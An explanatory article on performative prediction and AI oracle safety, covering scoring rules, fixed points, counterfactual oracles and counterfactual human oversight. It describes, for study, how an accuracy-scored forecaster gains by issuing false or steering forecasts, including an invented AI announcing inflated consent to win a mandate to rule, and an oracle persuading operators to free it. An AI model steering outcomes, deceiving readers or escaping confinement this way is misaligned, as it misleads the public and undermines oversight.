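# Counterfactual oracles and other designs that keep forecasts from steering their outcomes

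## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The idea appeals to researchers because a system that just reports what it believes seems less likely to develop its own plans for the world. But as Heitzig (2026) explains in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, people act on the answers, so an answer becomes one of the causes of the event it describes. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can then gain by influencing the event as well as by understanding it.

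Several designs aim to remove what a forecaster gains by steering the outcome it forecasts. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when a random draw has hidden its answer from everyone. Other designs have the system forecast a world without itself, train it without regard to the effects of its answers, or fix in advance which of several self-fulfilling answers it must give. A difficult case for all of them is an AI system that forecasts whether people would consent to its own authority.

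Performative forecasts are common and older than AI. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of machine-learning work on the subject, gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route home from a concert. Enough drivers take the route that it stops being the fastest, so the forecast is self-negating. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default, the higher rate may cause the default. Sometimes forecasts are made in order to change the outcome, as when some American school districts predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can help them graduate.

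### Reaction curves and scores

If *p* is the announced forecast and *g(p)* is the result after people read it, the function *g* is called the reaction curve. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people read it, that is, if *g(p) = p*. The unread baseline is the result when nobody reads any forecast. It is a separate number and need not match any special point on the curve, such as a fixed point.

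An election shows the difference. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models voters who stay at home when their candidate looks certain to win. The more extreme the forecast, the further it pulls the true probability back towards one half, according to the formula

*g(p) = 0.5s + (1 − s)b*, with *s = 4(p − 0.5)²*,

where *b* is the unread baseline. Take a candidate who would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published anything. Announce 0.9, and the probability drops to about 0.64. Announce 0.78, and it settles at about 0.78. The honest private estimate is wrong once it is public, while a number that was wrong in private comes true. This does not always happen. The same work has a simpler curve on which the probability just drifts part of the way towards whatever the forecaster announced, and there the baseline is itself a fixed point: a forecaster who announces it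 pulls the probability nowhere.

To reward a forecaster one needs a score. A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest, on average, when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. The standard example is the quadratic rule. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and pay

*1 − (p − y)²*.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability *q*. With probability *q* it expects to receive *1 − (1 − p)²*, and with probability *1 − q* it expects *1 − p²*. The average of the two comes to

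*1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)*.

Only the middle term contains *p*, and it is zero when *p = q*, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.7, and 0.75 from reporting either 0.5 or 0.9. The rule also works when *y* is a share of a population, and the best report is then the share the forecaster expects on average.

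The proof of honesty depends on this proviso. The forecaster can ignore the last term, *q(1 − q)*, only because the forecast does not affect *q*. With a reaction curve, *q* changes with *p*, so the proof fails.

### The argument over public prediction

Social scientists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before anyone proposed an oracle. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, held that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that alters the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. He thought this problem applied to predictions about the social world in general, but not to forecasts of natural events.

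Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite danger in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start and provokes the behaviour that makes it true. In his example, set in 1932, depositors hear that a sound bank is insolvent, believe it and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict. He also saw that such prophecies badly corrupt the evidence, since the prophet can cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right all along. He mentions the prophecy that defeats itself, which he called "suicidal", in a footnote. In the vocabulary above, "the bank will stand" and "the bank will fail" are both fixed points, but only the first agrees with the unread baseline.

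In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, responded to Morgenstern's fear that no public forecast could be right. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true even though it changes events. They and Simon found that it can if the outcome stays within bounds and depends continuously on the prediction. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the real difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. If you can work out what would happen without a public prediction, publishing one adds no further obstacle in principle.

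### Why a fixed point exists, and why there may be several

The proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the result from 0 to 1 up the side. Every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right is a forecast that matches its result. Suppose the reaction curve is any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the result cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 1 and the result cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the point where they meet is a fixed point.

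The curve can cross the diagonal more than once. For example, it crosses three times if it dips below the diagonal, rises above it and falls below it again. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be accurate once announced, because 0.1 drives investment away and 0.9 attracts it, but the forecast of 0.8 is unstable.

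Between two fixed points, the result rises by exactly as much as the forecast, so the curve must be steeper than the diagonal somewhere unless it runs along the diagonal the whole way. Except in that case, there can be several fixed points only if people react more than one for one over some range, so that a forecast ten points higher moves the result by more than ten points. If reactions are always weaker than one for one, there is exactly one fixed point. In Palacio-Vera's model, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a jam. Expectations fulfil themselves when nearly everyone is a tracker, which suggests that crowds of trackers produce these strong reactions.

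How strongly real voters follow a forecast is less clear. A bandwagon effect occurs when voters move to the party that leads in the polls, and an underdog effect when they move to the one that trails. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) reports conflicting findings in the published literature on the strength of both effects.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a paper in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, set out to refute Simon's use of the 1954 theorem. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, argued that the theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. He is right that people come in whole numbers, so a curve that counts them moves in steps and might jump over the diagonal without touching it. If each small change in the forecast sways one person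 at most, the best forecast misses by only one person, which hardly matters in a whole country. A large jump is more serious. If 70 per cent of people turn out whenever the forecast is below one half, and 30 per cent whenever it is one half or more, no single announcement can be right.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can get around even this problem if allowed to randomise. In the turnout example, it can announce either just under 50% or exactly 50%, with equal probability. The average forecast and the average result are then both about 50%. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such calibrated predictions efficiently by issuing forecasts and observing the outcomes, however abruptly those outcomes change with the forecast. The paper also shows that these predictions may be of little use, because they can match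 outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them. In the turnout example, every forecast is off by 20 percentage points. The method also needs many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, which somebody forecasting a one-time vote does not have.

Two more reservations concern what the forecaster must know. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera adds that to find Grunberg and Modigliani's fixed point, a forecaster has to know the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a fixed point may exist without anyone ever finding it. This was close to a decisive objection for a human statistical office in 1954. It weighs less against a very capable AI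 system, which might model its readers well enough to find every fixed point.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A forecast can keep proving accurate and still cause harm. Hospitals use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors use the predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and then treats only the patients with the longest expected survival. Fast-growing tumours are deadlier, so patients who have them lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds the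 therapy from the patients it was helping.

The usual check does not catch this. Doctors often judge such a model by its discrimination, which is how often it gives a patient who survived a better chance of survival than one who died. In an invented example with two groups of equal size, 60 per cent of patients with slow tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast tumours survived six months under the old policy. The model ranks 60 per cent of such pairs correctly, counting ties as half. After the change, survival among patients with fast tumours falls to 20 per cent, so more patients die, yet the model's score rises to 71 per cent.

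The radiotherapy centre is a hypothetical example that van Amsterdam and colleagues based on realistic medical assumptions and supported with proofs and simulations, not hospital observations. It imitates a real practice, since doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. The model in the example still ranks patients correctly after doctors start to use it, but its percentages become wrong. It predicted a 40 per cent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and their actual chance was 20 per cent. A check of calibration (whether 40 per cent of those given a 40 per cent chance do survive) would reveal the error. But a companion result shows that, in the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has changed nothing, and so was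 useless for deciding on treatment.

### A forecast of consent

Now take an invented case in which the forecast concerns the forecaster. An AI system forecasts the share of people who would accept its rule. A majority counts as a mandate, the authority to govern that a people's consent is supposed to confer. (Whether a bare majority of acceptances really amounts to consent is a separate matter.) The numbers are illustrative; no survey or experiment lies behind them. If nobody reads a forecast, 45 per cent of people accept, so the unread baseline is 0.45 and there is no mandate. If people do read it, the share that accepts is:

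- *g(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p* for forecasts up to 0.4
- *g(p) = 2.5p − 0.75* for forecasts from 0.4 to 0.6
- *g(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p* for forecasts above 0.6

The curve is continuous because its pieces meet at 0.25 when *p* is 0.4 and at 0.75 when *p* is 0.6. People react little to small differences between two low forecasts or between two high ones. They react strongly to small differences near the halfway mark, because these can change which side they expect to win, and many of them would rather be on the winning side.

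Setting each piece equal to *p* gives the candidate fixed points. The low piece gives *0.75p = 0.15*, so *p = 0.2*. The middle piece gives *1.5p = 0.75*, so *p = 0.5*. The high piece gives *0.75p = 0.6*, so *p = 0.8*. Each solution falls inside the range where its piece applies, so all three are fixed points.

| Announced share | Share that then accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.225 |
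| 0.45 (the unread baseline) | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 | 0.775 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fixed point at 0.5 is unstable. If the announced forecast is 0.49, 47.5 per cent accept. If that figure is then published as a correction, the share falls to about 44 per cent, and further corrections take it to 34, then 24, and on towards 20. This assumes that people react to each new figure as they would have to a first one. Starting from 0.51, the same process raises the share towards 80 per cent. The outer two fixed points are stable, because an error of one point in the forecast moves the result by only a quarter of a point.

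Publishing the unread baseline does not work either. If a system truthfully announces that 45 per cent would accept its rule, only 37.5 per cent then do, and if it keeps correcting its forecast, the figure ends near 20 per cent. If it announces 80 per cent instead, exactly 80 per cent accept, which gives it a mandate it would not have had if it had said nothing.

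## Why scoring for accuracy rewards steering

Whether the system in the consent example would announce 80 per cent depends on its reward. Suppose its operators pay it for accuracy. They publish its forecast *p*, give people time to react, then pick one person at random and ask whether that person accepts the system's rule. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the quadratic rule turns the answer into a score. The chance of a yes is *g(p)*, so the expected loss (the gap between the expected score and a perfect score of 1) is

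*(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p))*.

Call *(p − g(p))²* the error and *g(p)(1 − g(p))* the unpredictability. Unpredictability is 0.25 when yes and no are equally likely, and it falls towards zero as either becomes certain. If nobody reads the forecast, the forecaster can't change the unpredictability, so it does best by making the error zero. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring explicitly assumed that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. When people read the forecast, unpredictability also depends on *p*, and the forecaster can lower its loss by making people easier to predict.

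A forecaster scored for accuracy can steer outcomes by choosing, among several fixed points, one where people are most predictable. It can also announce a number that its own calculations show to be false, if the announcement makes people predictable enough to outweigh the error.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

At a fixed point the error is zero, so the loss is just *p(1 − p)*. On the consent curve, the loss is 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.25 at 0.5. A forecaster that gave only self-fulfilling answers would therefore never announce 0.5.

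Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that something similar happens under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. Write *G(p)* for the expected score of a forecaster that reports *p* when the probability really is *p*. For every strictly proper rule, the graph of *G* between any two of its points lies below the straight line that joins them, so a fixed point between two others always scores less than at least one of them. Under the quadratic rule, *G* is lowest at one half and rises equally on both sides, so the fixed point farthest from one half scores best. The same is true of the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.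 Developers use this rule with the sign reversed as the loss when they train large language models.

Their example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The reaction curve is

*g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)*,

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule the losses there are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster restricted to self-fulfilling answers would have no reason, as far as its score goes, to prefer the answer that probably saves the bank to the one that probably ruins it.

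### False reports that score better

Without the restriction, the newspaper's system can achieve an even lower loss. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the loss falls to 0.054. At the other end of the curve, its lowest possible loss is about 0.078. The best-scoring report is therefore false, and it very probably destroys the bank.

Oesterheld and colleagues study this in general, assuming that the forecaster knows the reaction curve and the scoring rule's designer does not. The forecaster picks the report with the highest expected score, taking the report's own effects into account. (Some training methods settle on a fixed point without searching for the best score.) A report counts as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made that report, so the honest reports are exactly the fixed points.

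They prove that no strictly proper rule guarantees honesty. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, say 0.6, there is a reaction curve whose only fixed point is 0.6, with people reacting less than one for one throughout, on which some other report scores higher. Suppose first that people are so suggestible that every forecast comes true. Every report is then honest, and because *G* is strictly convex, some report scores higher than a report of 0.6. Now suppose people are very slightly less suggestible, so that results move a little towards 0.6. Only 0.6 still comes exactly true, but the other report's score has barely changed, so it is still higher.

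For instance, let *g(p) = 0.9p + 0.06*. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected quadratic loss is 0.24. If the forecaster announces 1 instead, the event's probability becomes 0.96 and the expected loss falls to 0.04. A question with only one self-fulfilling answer can therefore still be unsafe to ask, because the forecaster may score better by giving a different answer that shifts the outcome.

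A little calculus shows how common this is. Set the slope of the quadratic loss to zero, and any best report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

*p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − ½)*,

where *g′(p)* is the slope of the reaction curve at *p*. The left side is the amount by which the report is wrong. It is zero only if the curve is flat at that point or the report is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a matching result for smooth, strictly proper rules in general: draw a smooth reaction curve at random from a broad class, and with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report. Perdomo likewise observes that a forecaster can perform better by steering than by settling for calibrated predictions.

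The equation also gives the direction of the falsehood. The slope is positive when people follow the forecast, which leads the forecaster to exaggerate away from one half, and negative when they react against it, which leads the forecaster to understate. In the earlier election example, the honest public forecast was about 0.78, but the best-scoring one is about 0.70. The lower forecast keeps supporters worried enough to vote, so the candidate wins with probability 0.83. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* reports the same pattern for the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules, though it measures honesty against the unread baseline.

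### The best reports on the consent curve

On the consent curve the best-scoring reports are 0.05 and 0.95.

| Report | Share that accepts | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.136 | 0.149 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.006 | 0.234 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 | 0.838 | 0.013 | 0.136 | 0.149 |

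Raising the forecast from 0.80 to 0.95 adds about 0.013 of error and removes about 0.024 of unpredictability. The system announces that 95 per cent of people would accept its rule when, by its own calculation, only about 84 per cent will do so after hearing the forecast. Without a forecast to read, 45 per cent would accept the rule, but announcing 0.45 would earn the system close to its worst possible score.

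Reports of near-universal refusal and near-universal acclaim tie for the best score, so any slight further preference decides which one the system announces. A reward of one thousandth of a point for remaining in use would be enough to determine who governs. The tie is exact only because the invented curve is symmetrical. The bank's curve isn't, so its shape determines which report scores best. That is no more reassuring, because the more predictable outcome need not be the better one. Heitzig suggests that hidden goals could enter a system this way, including a preference for worlds that are easier to predict.

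### How false the best report can be

The same equation limits how wrong the best report can be. No report is more than 0.5 away from one half, so under the quadratic rule the error is at most half the slope of the curve at that report. Oesterheld and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for smooth, strictly proper rules and any number of outcomes. The logarithmic rule has a tighter bound than the quadratic, about 0.22 times the slope. On the consent curve, a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule would announce about 0.87 rather than 0.95, and about 82 per cent would accept.

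These bounds limit how far the report is from the result, but the report can be much further from the honest answer, which is the fixed point. If the slope never exceeds some limit *L* below 1, the greatest possible distance between the best report and the fixed point is the bound divided by *1 − L*. That figure grows without limit as *L* approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no single strictly proper rule keeps the report near the fixed point on every curve with a slope below 1. In the example with a fixed point at 0.6, the announcement of 1 was 40 points from the honest answer, but someone who checked it against events would think it excellent because it was wrong by only 4 points.

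### Scoring rules that come close to honesty

For a question with two possible outcomes, the designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing an unusual scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a family of rules for which *G(p)* grows in proportion to *e* raised to the power *Kp*. The error in the best report is then at most the slope divided by *K*, which shrinks as *K* grows.

Such rules reward precision very unevenly. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for precise forecasts near two thirds but only a few cents for precise forecasts near one half, and an AI system trained on the rule might predict much worse where the reward is tiny. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with a comparable guarantee has this disparity, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

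An exponential rule creates a more serious problem for a forecast of consent. It makes the forecaster report something close to a fixed point, but it also scores some fixed points far higher than others. With *K = 10*, the system would announce about 0.83 on the consent curve and about 81 per cent would accept, so the forecast would be fairly accurate. But an honest report of 0.8 scores roughly 400 times as high as an honest report of 0.2. The mirror image of the rule favours 0.2 by the same factor, so whoever chooses the rule in effect decides the result.

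With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even nearly honest reports. For any given limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, there is a level of error that no proper rule can guarantee to stay within. When influence is weak, this unavoidable error shrinks no faster than the influence does. With two outcomes, a report can move only up or down a line, and a steep enough rule heavily penalizes every move away from honesty. With three outcomes, the possible reports fill a triangle, crossed by contours that connect reports that would earn the same expected score if they were honest. The proof constructs a population that responds to a step along a contour by shifting the outcome probabilities to where scores are higher. The forecaster loses little by taking that step and gains from the response. A consent question that allowed people to answer "undecided" would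 already have three outcomes.

Auditing might also help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds an expected fine that grows with the distance between the report and the unread baseline. On the two kinds of reaction curve it studies, larger fines bring the report closer to the baseline, but under a strictly proper rule no fine makes the baseline the best report unless the baseline is 0, 0.5 or 1. Combining the fine with a flat salary does make the baseline the best report. However, the auditor then has to know roughly what the right forecast was, so it's unclear why the forecaster is needed. It's also unclear how to fine an algorithm.

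### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic rule to find out how large the errors might be. For two outcomes, they used straight reaction curves with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the position of the fixed point. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst errors reached the bound, which is 25 percentage points at 0.5. At steeper slopes the worst errors were smaller, because a report cannot go below 0 or above 1 and because nearly every report comes true when the line is close to the diagonal.

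The experiment with five outcomes used 1,000 random reaction functions, minus 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. In the remaining 948, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. It exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The best report's distance from the honest answer averaged 0.15. The error correlated more strongly with the honest answer's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31).

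These figures come from a toy model whose random functions give the forecast a good deal of influence by construction, and real reactions are rarely linear. The simulations give a sense of how false the best report is when people respond to it, but they aren't evidence of how strongly people respond in practice.

### Asking more than one person

On the consent curve, the gain from a false report depends on scoring a single person's answer. If the operators ask *n* people and score the share who accept, the unpredictability shrinks by a factor of *n*. With 100 people, the best report at the upper end of the curve falls from 0.95 to about 0.801.

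Boeken and colleagues remove the rest. They charge the forecaster

*(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)*,

where *s* is the share of the *n* people who said yes. The subtracted part estimates the unpredictability that remains, and on average the charge equals the error *(p − g(p))²* exactly, even with only two people. A false report no longer pays.

The forecaster can still choose among fixed points. Reports of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 now all have an expected penalty of zero, so 0.5 no longer scores worse than the others. The method also needs several independent outcomes under the same forecast, so it can work for a survey but not for a single bank run. If a scandal on the eve of the survey could sway everybody at once, people's answers are not independent, and the forecaster can again gain by making the overall share easier to predict.

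### Forecasters with little influence

Most forecasters barely influence the events they forecast, so one could object that this problem is mainly theoretical. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of such influence called performative power, which is a platform's ability to steer a population by, for example, changing its published predictions. The bounds support the objection for a forecaster with very little performative power. If people shift by 2 points for every 100 points in the forecast, the best report under the quadratic rule is wrong by at most 1 point.

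Prediction markets are an example of this. In a simple model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the public forecast is an average of the traders' reports, weighted by their capital. The bound on each trader's error is proportional to that trader's weight, so a market of small traders settles close to a fixed point. A large trader can still make the market forecast wrong even when the small traders' own reports are nearly right.

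But a forecaster's influence can grow, because people have more reason to react to a forecaster with a good record. If an AI system outperformed its rivals, its reaction curve would probably steepen. At a slope of 0.2, the permitted error is already 10 points.

The bounds also don't restrict the choice among fixed points, where the error is always zero. On the consent curve, people react weakly to changes in forecasts near 20 or 80 per cent, with acceptance moving a quarter of a point for each point the forecast moves. Researchers who tested the system's influence by slightly raising and lowering a published forecast of 20 per cent would conclude that it had very little. They would miss the steep part of the curve around 50 per cent, and so would not see that the same system could have produced 80 per cent acceptance by forecasting it.

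## Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

A forecaster can raise its score by influencing people only if they read its forecast before the outcome it is scored on. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) so that a random draw determines whether a forecast is read or scored, but never both. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

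Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, confined so that it can affect the world only through its answers. At least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into setting it free, and escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in that position would give that answer to every question. They argue that a design that is safe in this case should also be safe in easier ones.

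### From question to reward

The procedure has five steps:

1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months' time, and specify where a machine will later look up the true value.
2. The oracle writes its answer, *o*, into a store that nobody can see.
3. A random device decides whether an erasure event, *E*, occurs. The probability is small, and the oracle cannot predict the result.
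4. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the stored answer and pays the oracle the score *S(F, o)*.

The oracle has to answer before the draw that decides whether anyone will read its answer. Only hidden answers are scored, so an oracle that could predict that people would read its answer would have no incentive to make it accurate. Without that information, it has to give the same answer for both cases. The operators also have to switch it off before they read anything, so that no answer can earn it a reward by influencing its readers.

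Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads restricts what the operators can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, when it is erased, somebody tests the treatment anyway and the machine can read the result. The quality of the answers people do see therefore depends on what they do on the rare occasions when they see none. The answers can be any length, and the operators can ask many questions at once and reward the machine with the sum of the scores.

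The other design in the same paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider harmless, such as yes and no, and people always read its choice. A one-word answer is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the system. But it can still be self-fulfilling, and Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions where that can happen as the worst ones to ask such an oracle. "Would a majority accept this system's rule?" is a yes-or-no question, and with voters like those on the consent curve, either answer might come true if the oracle gave it.

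### Why the unread baseline is the best answer

Let *I_E* be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The counterfactual oracle's reward is then

*R = I_E S(F, o)*,

and its expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score when one occurs. A random device fixes the probability, so the oracle can only try to raise the expected score in the erasure cases. In those cases

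*E(F | E, o) = E(F | E)*.

Once an erasure occurs, nobody reads the answer, so the expected outcome doesn't depend on it. The whole argument relies on this independence, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty on the condition that the report cannot affect the outcome. The best answer is therefore *o = E(F | E)*, the expected outcome when nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a general family of scoring rules for which the proof is short. Take any smooth, strictly convex function *g*, with slope *g′*, and pay

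*S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)*.

The expected score after an erasure is *g(o) + (m − o)g′(o)*, where *m = E(F | E)*. This is the height at *m* of the tangent to *g* at *o*. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the score is highest when *o = m* and the tangent touches the curve at *m*.

After an erasure there are no readers whom the oracle could make more predictable. On the consent curve, where the unread baseline is 0.45, its expected quadratic loss from answering *p* is then

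*(p − 0.45)² + 0.2475*,

and the oracle cannot alter the second term. Answering 0.45 gives a loss of 0.2475. Answering 0.95, one of the two best reports under ordinary scoring, now gives 0.4975. The self-fulfilling answers 0.2 and 0.8 also score worse than 0.45, so the oracle no longer has several equally good answers to choose from. It answers 0.45, even though fewer people accept once they have read that.

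The draw also has to be random, even if the oracle isn't cunning, because *E(F | E)* is an average over only the cases in which erasures occur. If the operators hid answers only in quiet weeks, the oracle would learn to forecast quiet weeks. A random draw makes the hidden cases a fair sample of all cases, so their average outcome is also the average the other cases would have had if nobody had read the answer.

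In theory, if the oracle values only its reward, its best answer is the same however rare erasures are. But when erasures are rare, the oracle loses little by answering dishonestly. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, an oracle that answers 0.45 instead of 0.95 gains an average of only 0.0025 points per question, because the gain of 0.25 counts one time in a hundred. Any unintended preference for the mandate worth more than 0.0025 points would outweigh that gain. The operators can restore the original stakes by multiplying every score by 100.

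### Twenty-six invented companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small experiment. They invented 26 companies whose profits, if nobody reads a forecast, are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do read the forecast, investors and customers react to it, and a company with an unread profit of *u* and a forecast of *p* earns

*0.7u + 0.6p*.

If the oracle announces 6 for the company with an unread profit of 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If the oracle then corrects its forecast to 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88. With further corrections, the profit approaches 10.5, which is the fixed point because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

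The oracle was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's identity as input, output a profit, and learned only from erasure events. During training, its error in those events fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that people read did not. When a fully trained network announces *u*, the rule for profits means the company earns *1.3u*, so the forecast is too low by *0.3u*.

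| Unread profit, which the trained oracle announces | Profit once people read it | Remaining error | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 43.75 |

Across all 26 companies, the mean squared error on read forecasts is about 19.1, or a typical miss of about 4.4. More training would not reduce this error, because the network already gives exactly the answers that maximise its reward. A network trained on read forecasts could have settled at the fixed points instead. Its forecasts would then have been accurate, and every company with any profit would have earned 75 per cent more than if nobody had read a forecast.

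The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the unread baseline when it uses only hidden forecasts, but it hardly tests the safety claim. The network had 26 numbers to learn and contained no model of its readers, so it could not have manipulated them under any reward. The simulation also guaranteed that hidden forecasts had no effect, which someone running a real oracle would have to ensure.

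### Christiano's coin

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, arrived at almost the same design while working on a different problem. Some machines make decisions too fast and too often for a person to approve each one. In the Arbital article *Human in counterfactual loop*, he suggests that the machine flip a coin before each decision, weighted so that it very rarely lands heads (his example is 0.001 per cent of the time). The machine always acts at once on its prediction of what a person would say if the coin landed heads. It consults the person only when the coin does land heads, and the person can then take hours to reply.

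Heads corresponds to the erasure event, and the person's eventual reply corresponds to *F*. Christiano wants to use less human attention, since one person could oversee thousands of machines this way. He adds that the overseer could be a group, even a whole democracy, because the replies need not arrive quickly.

He gives two reasons why the chance of heads cannot fall to zero. If the machine consults people only once a century, they will forget what they are supposed to do, and the predictor needs examples to learn from. A capable system might need very few examples, because it can draw on other things it knows. For example, if someone has asked you to be careful with some boxes, you know they would object to a box falling without having to see it happen.

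In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano connects the coin to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually train a system on examples labelled with the right answers and then deploy it, but the deployed system may meet cases unlike any of those examples. He proposes that they keep training it on a random subset of the cases it meets in deployment, chosen only after it has answered. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot tell training cases from the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases should carry over. He thinks this is more than most applications need, but finds it reassuring that such a strong guarantee might be fairly easy to get.

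The guarantee concerns averages, so it is weaker than it sounds when a single bad answer could do great damage. Erasures remove the reward for harmful answers but are a poor way to detect them. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, people would read an average of 99 harmful answers before one was erased, however rarely the oracle gives them.

### The oracle as ordinary supervised learning

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a program compares a system's answer with a correct one, called a label, and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. In Dai's reading, an erasure means that the operators have picked the current question for training. The oracle's answer stays hidden until the label exists, though people may see the question. Training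 never stops, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes.

A counterfactual oracle differs from other supervised learning systems in where its labels come from. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that a system trained on independently produced labels keeps answering as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even when they do. But a system that forecasts share prices may get its labels from a market where traders have already acted on its forecasts, so it can be rewarded for steering prices. Randomly erasing some forecasts provides labels from a market in which nobody has seen the forecast.

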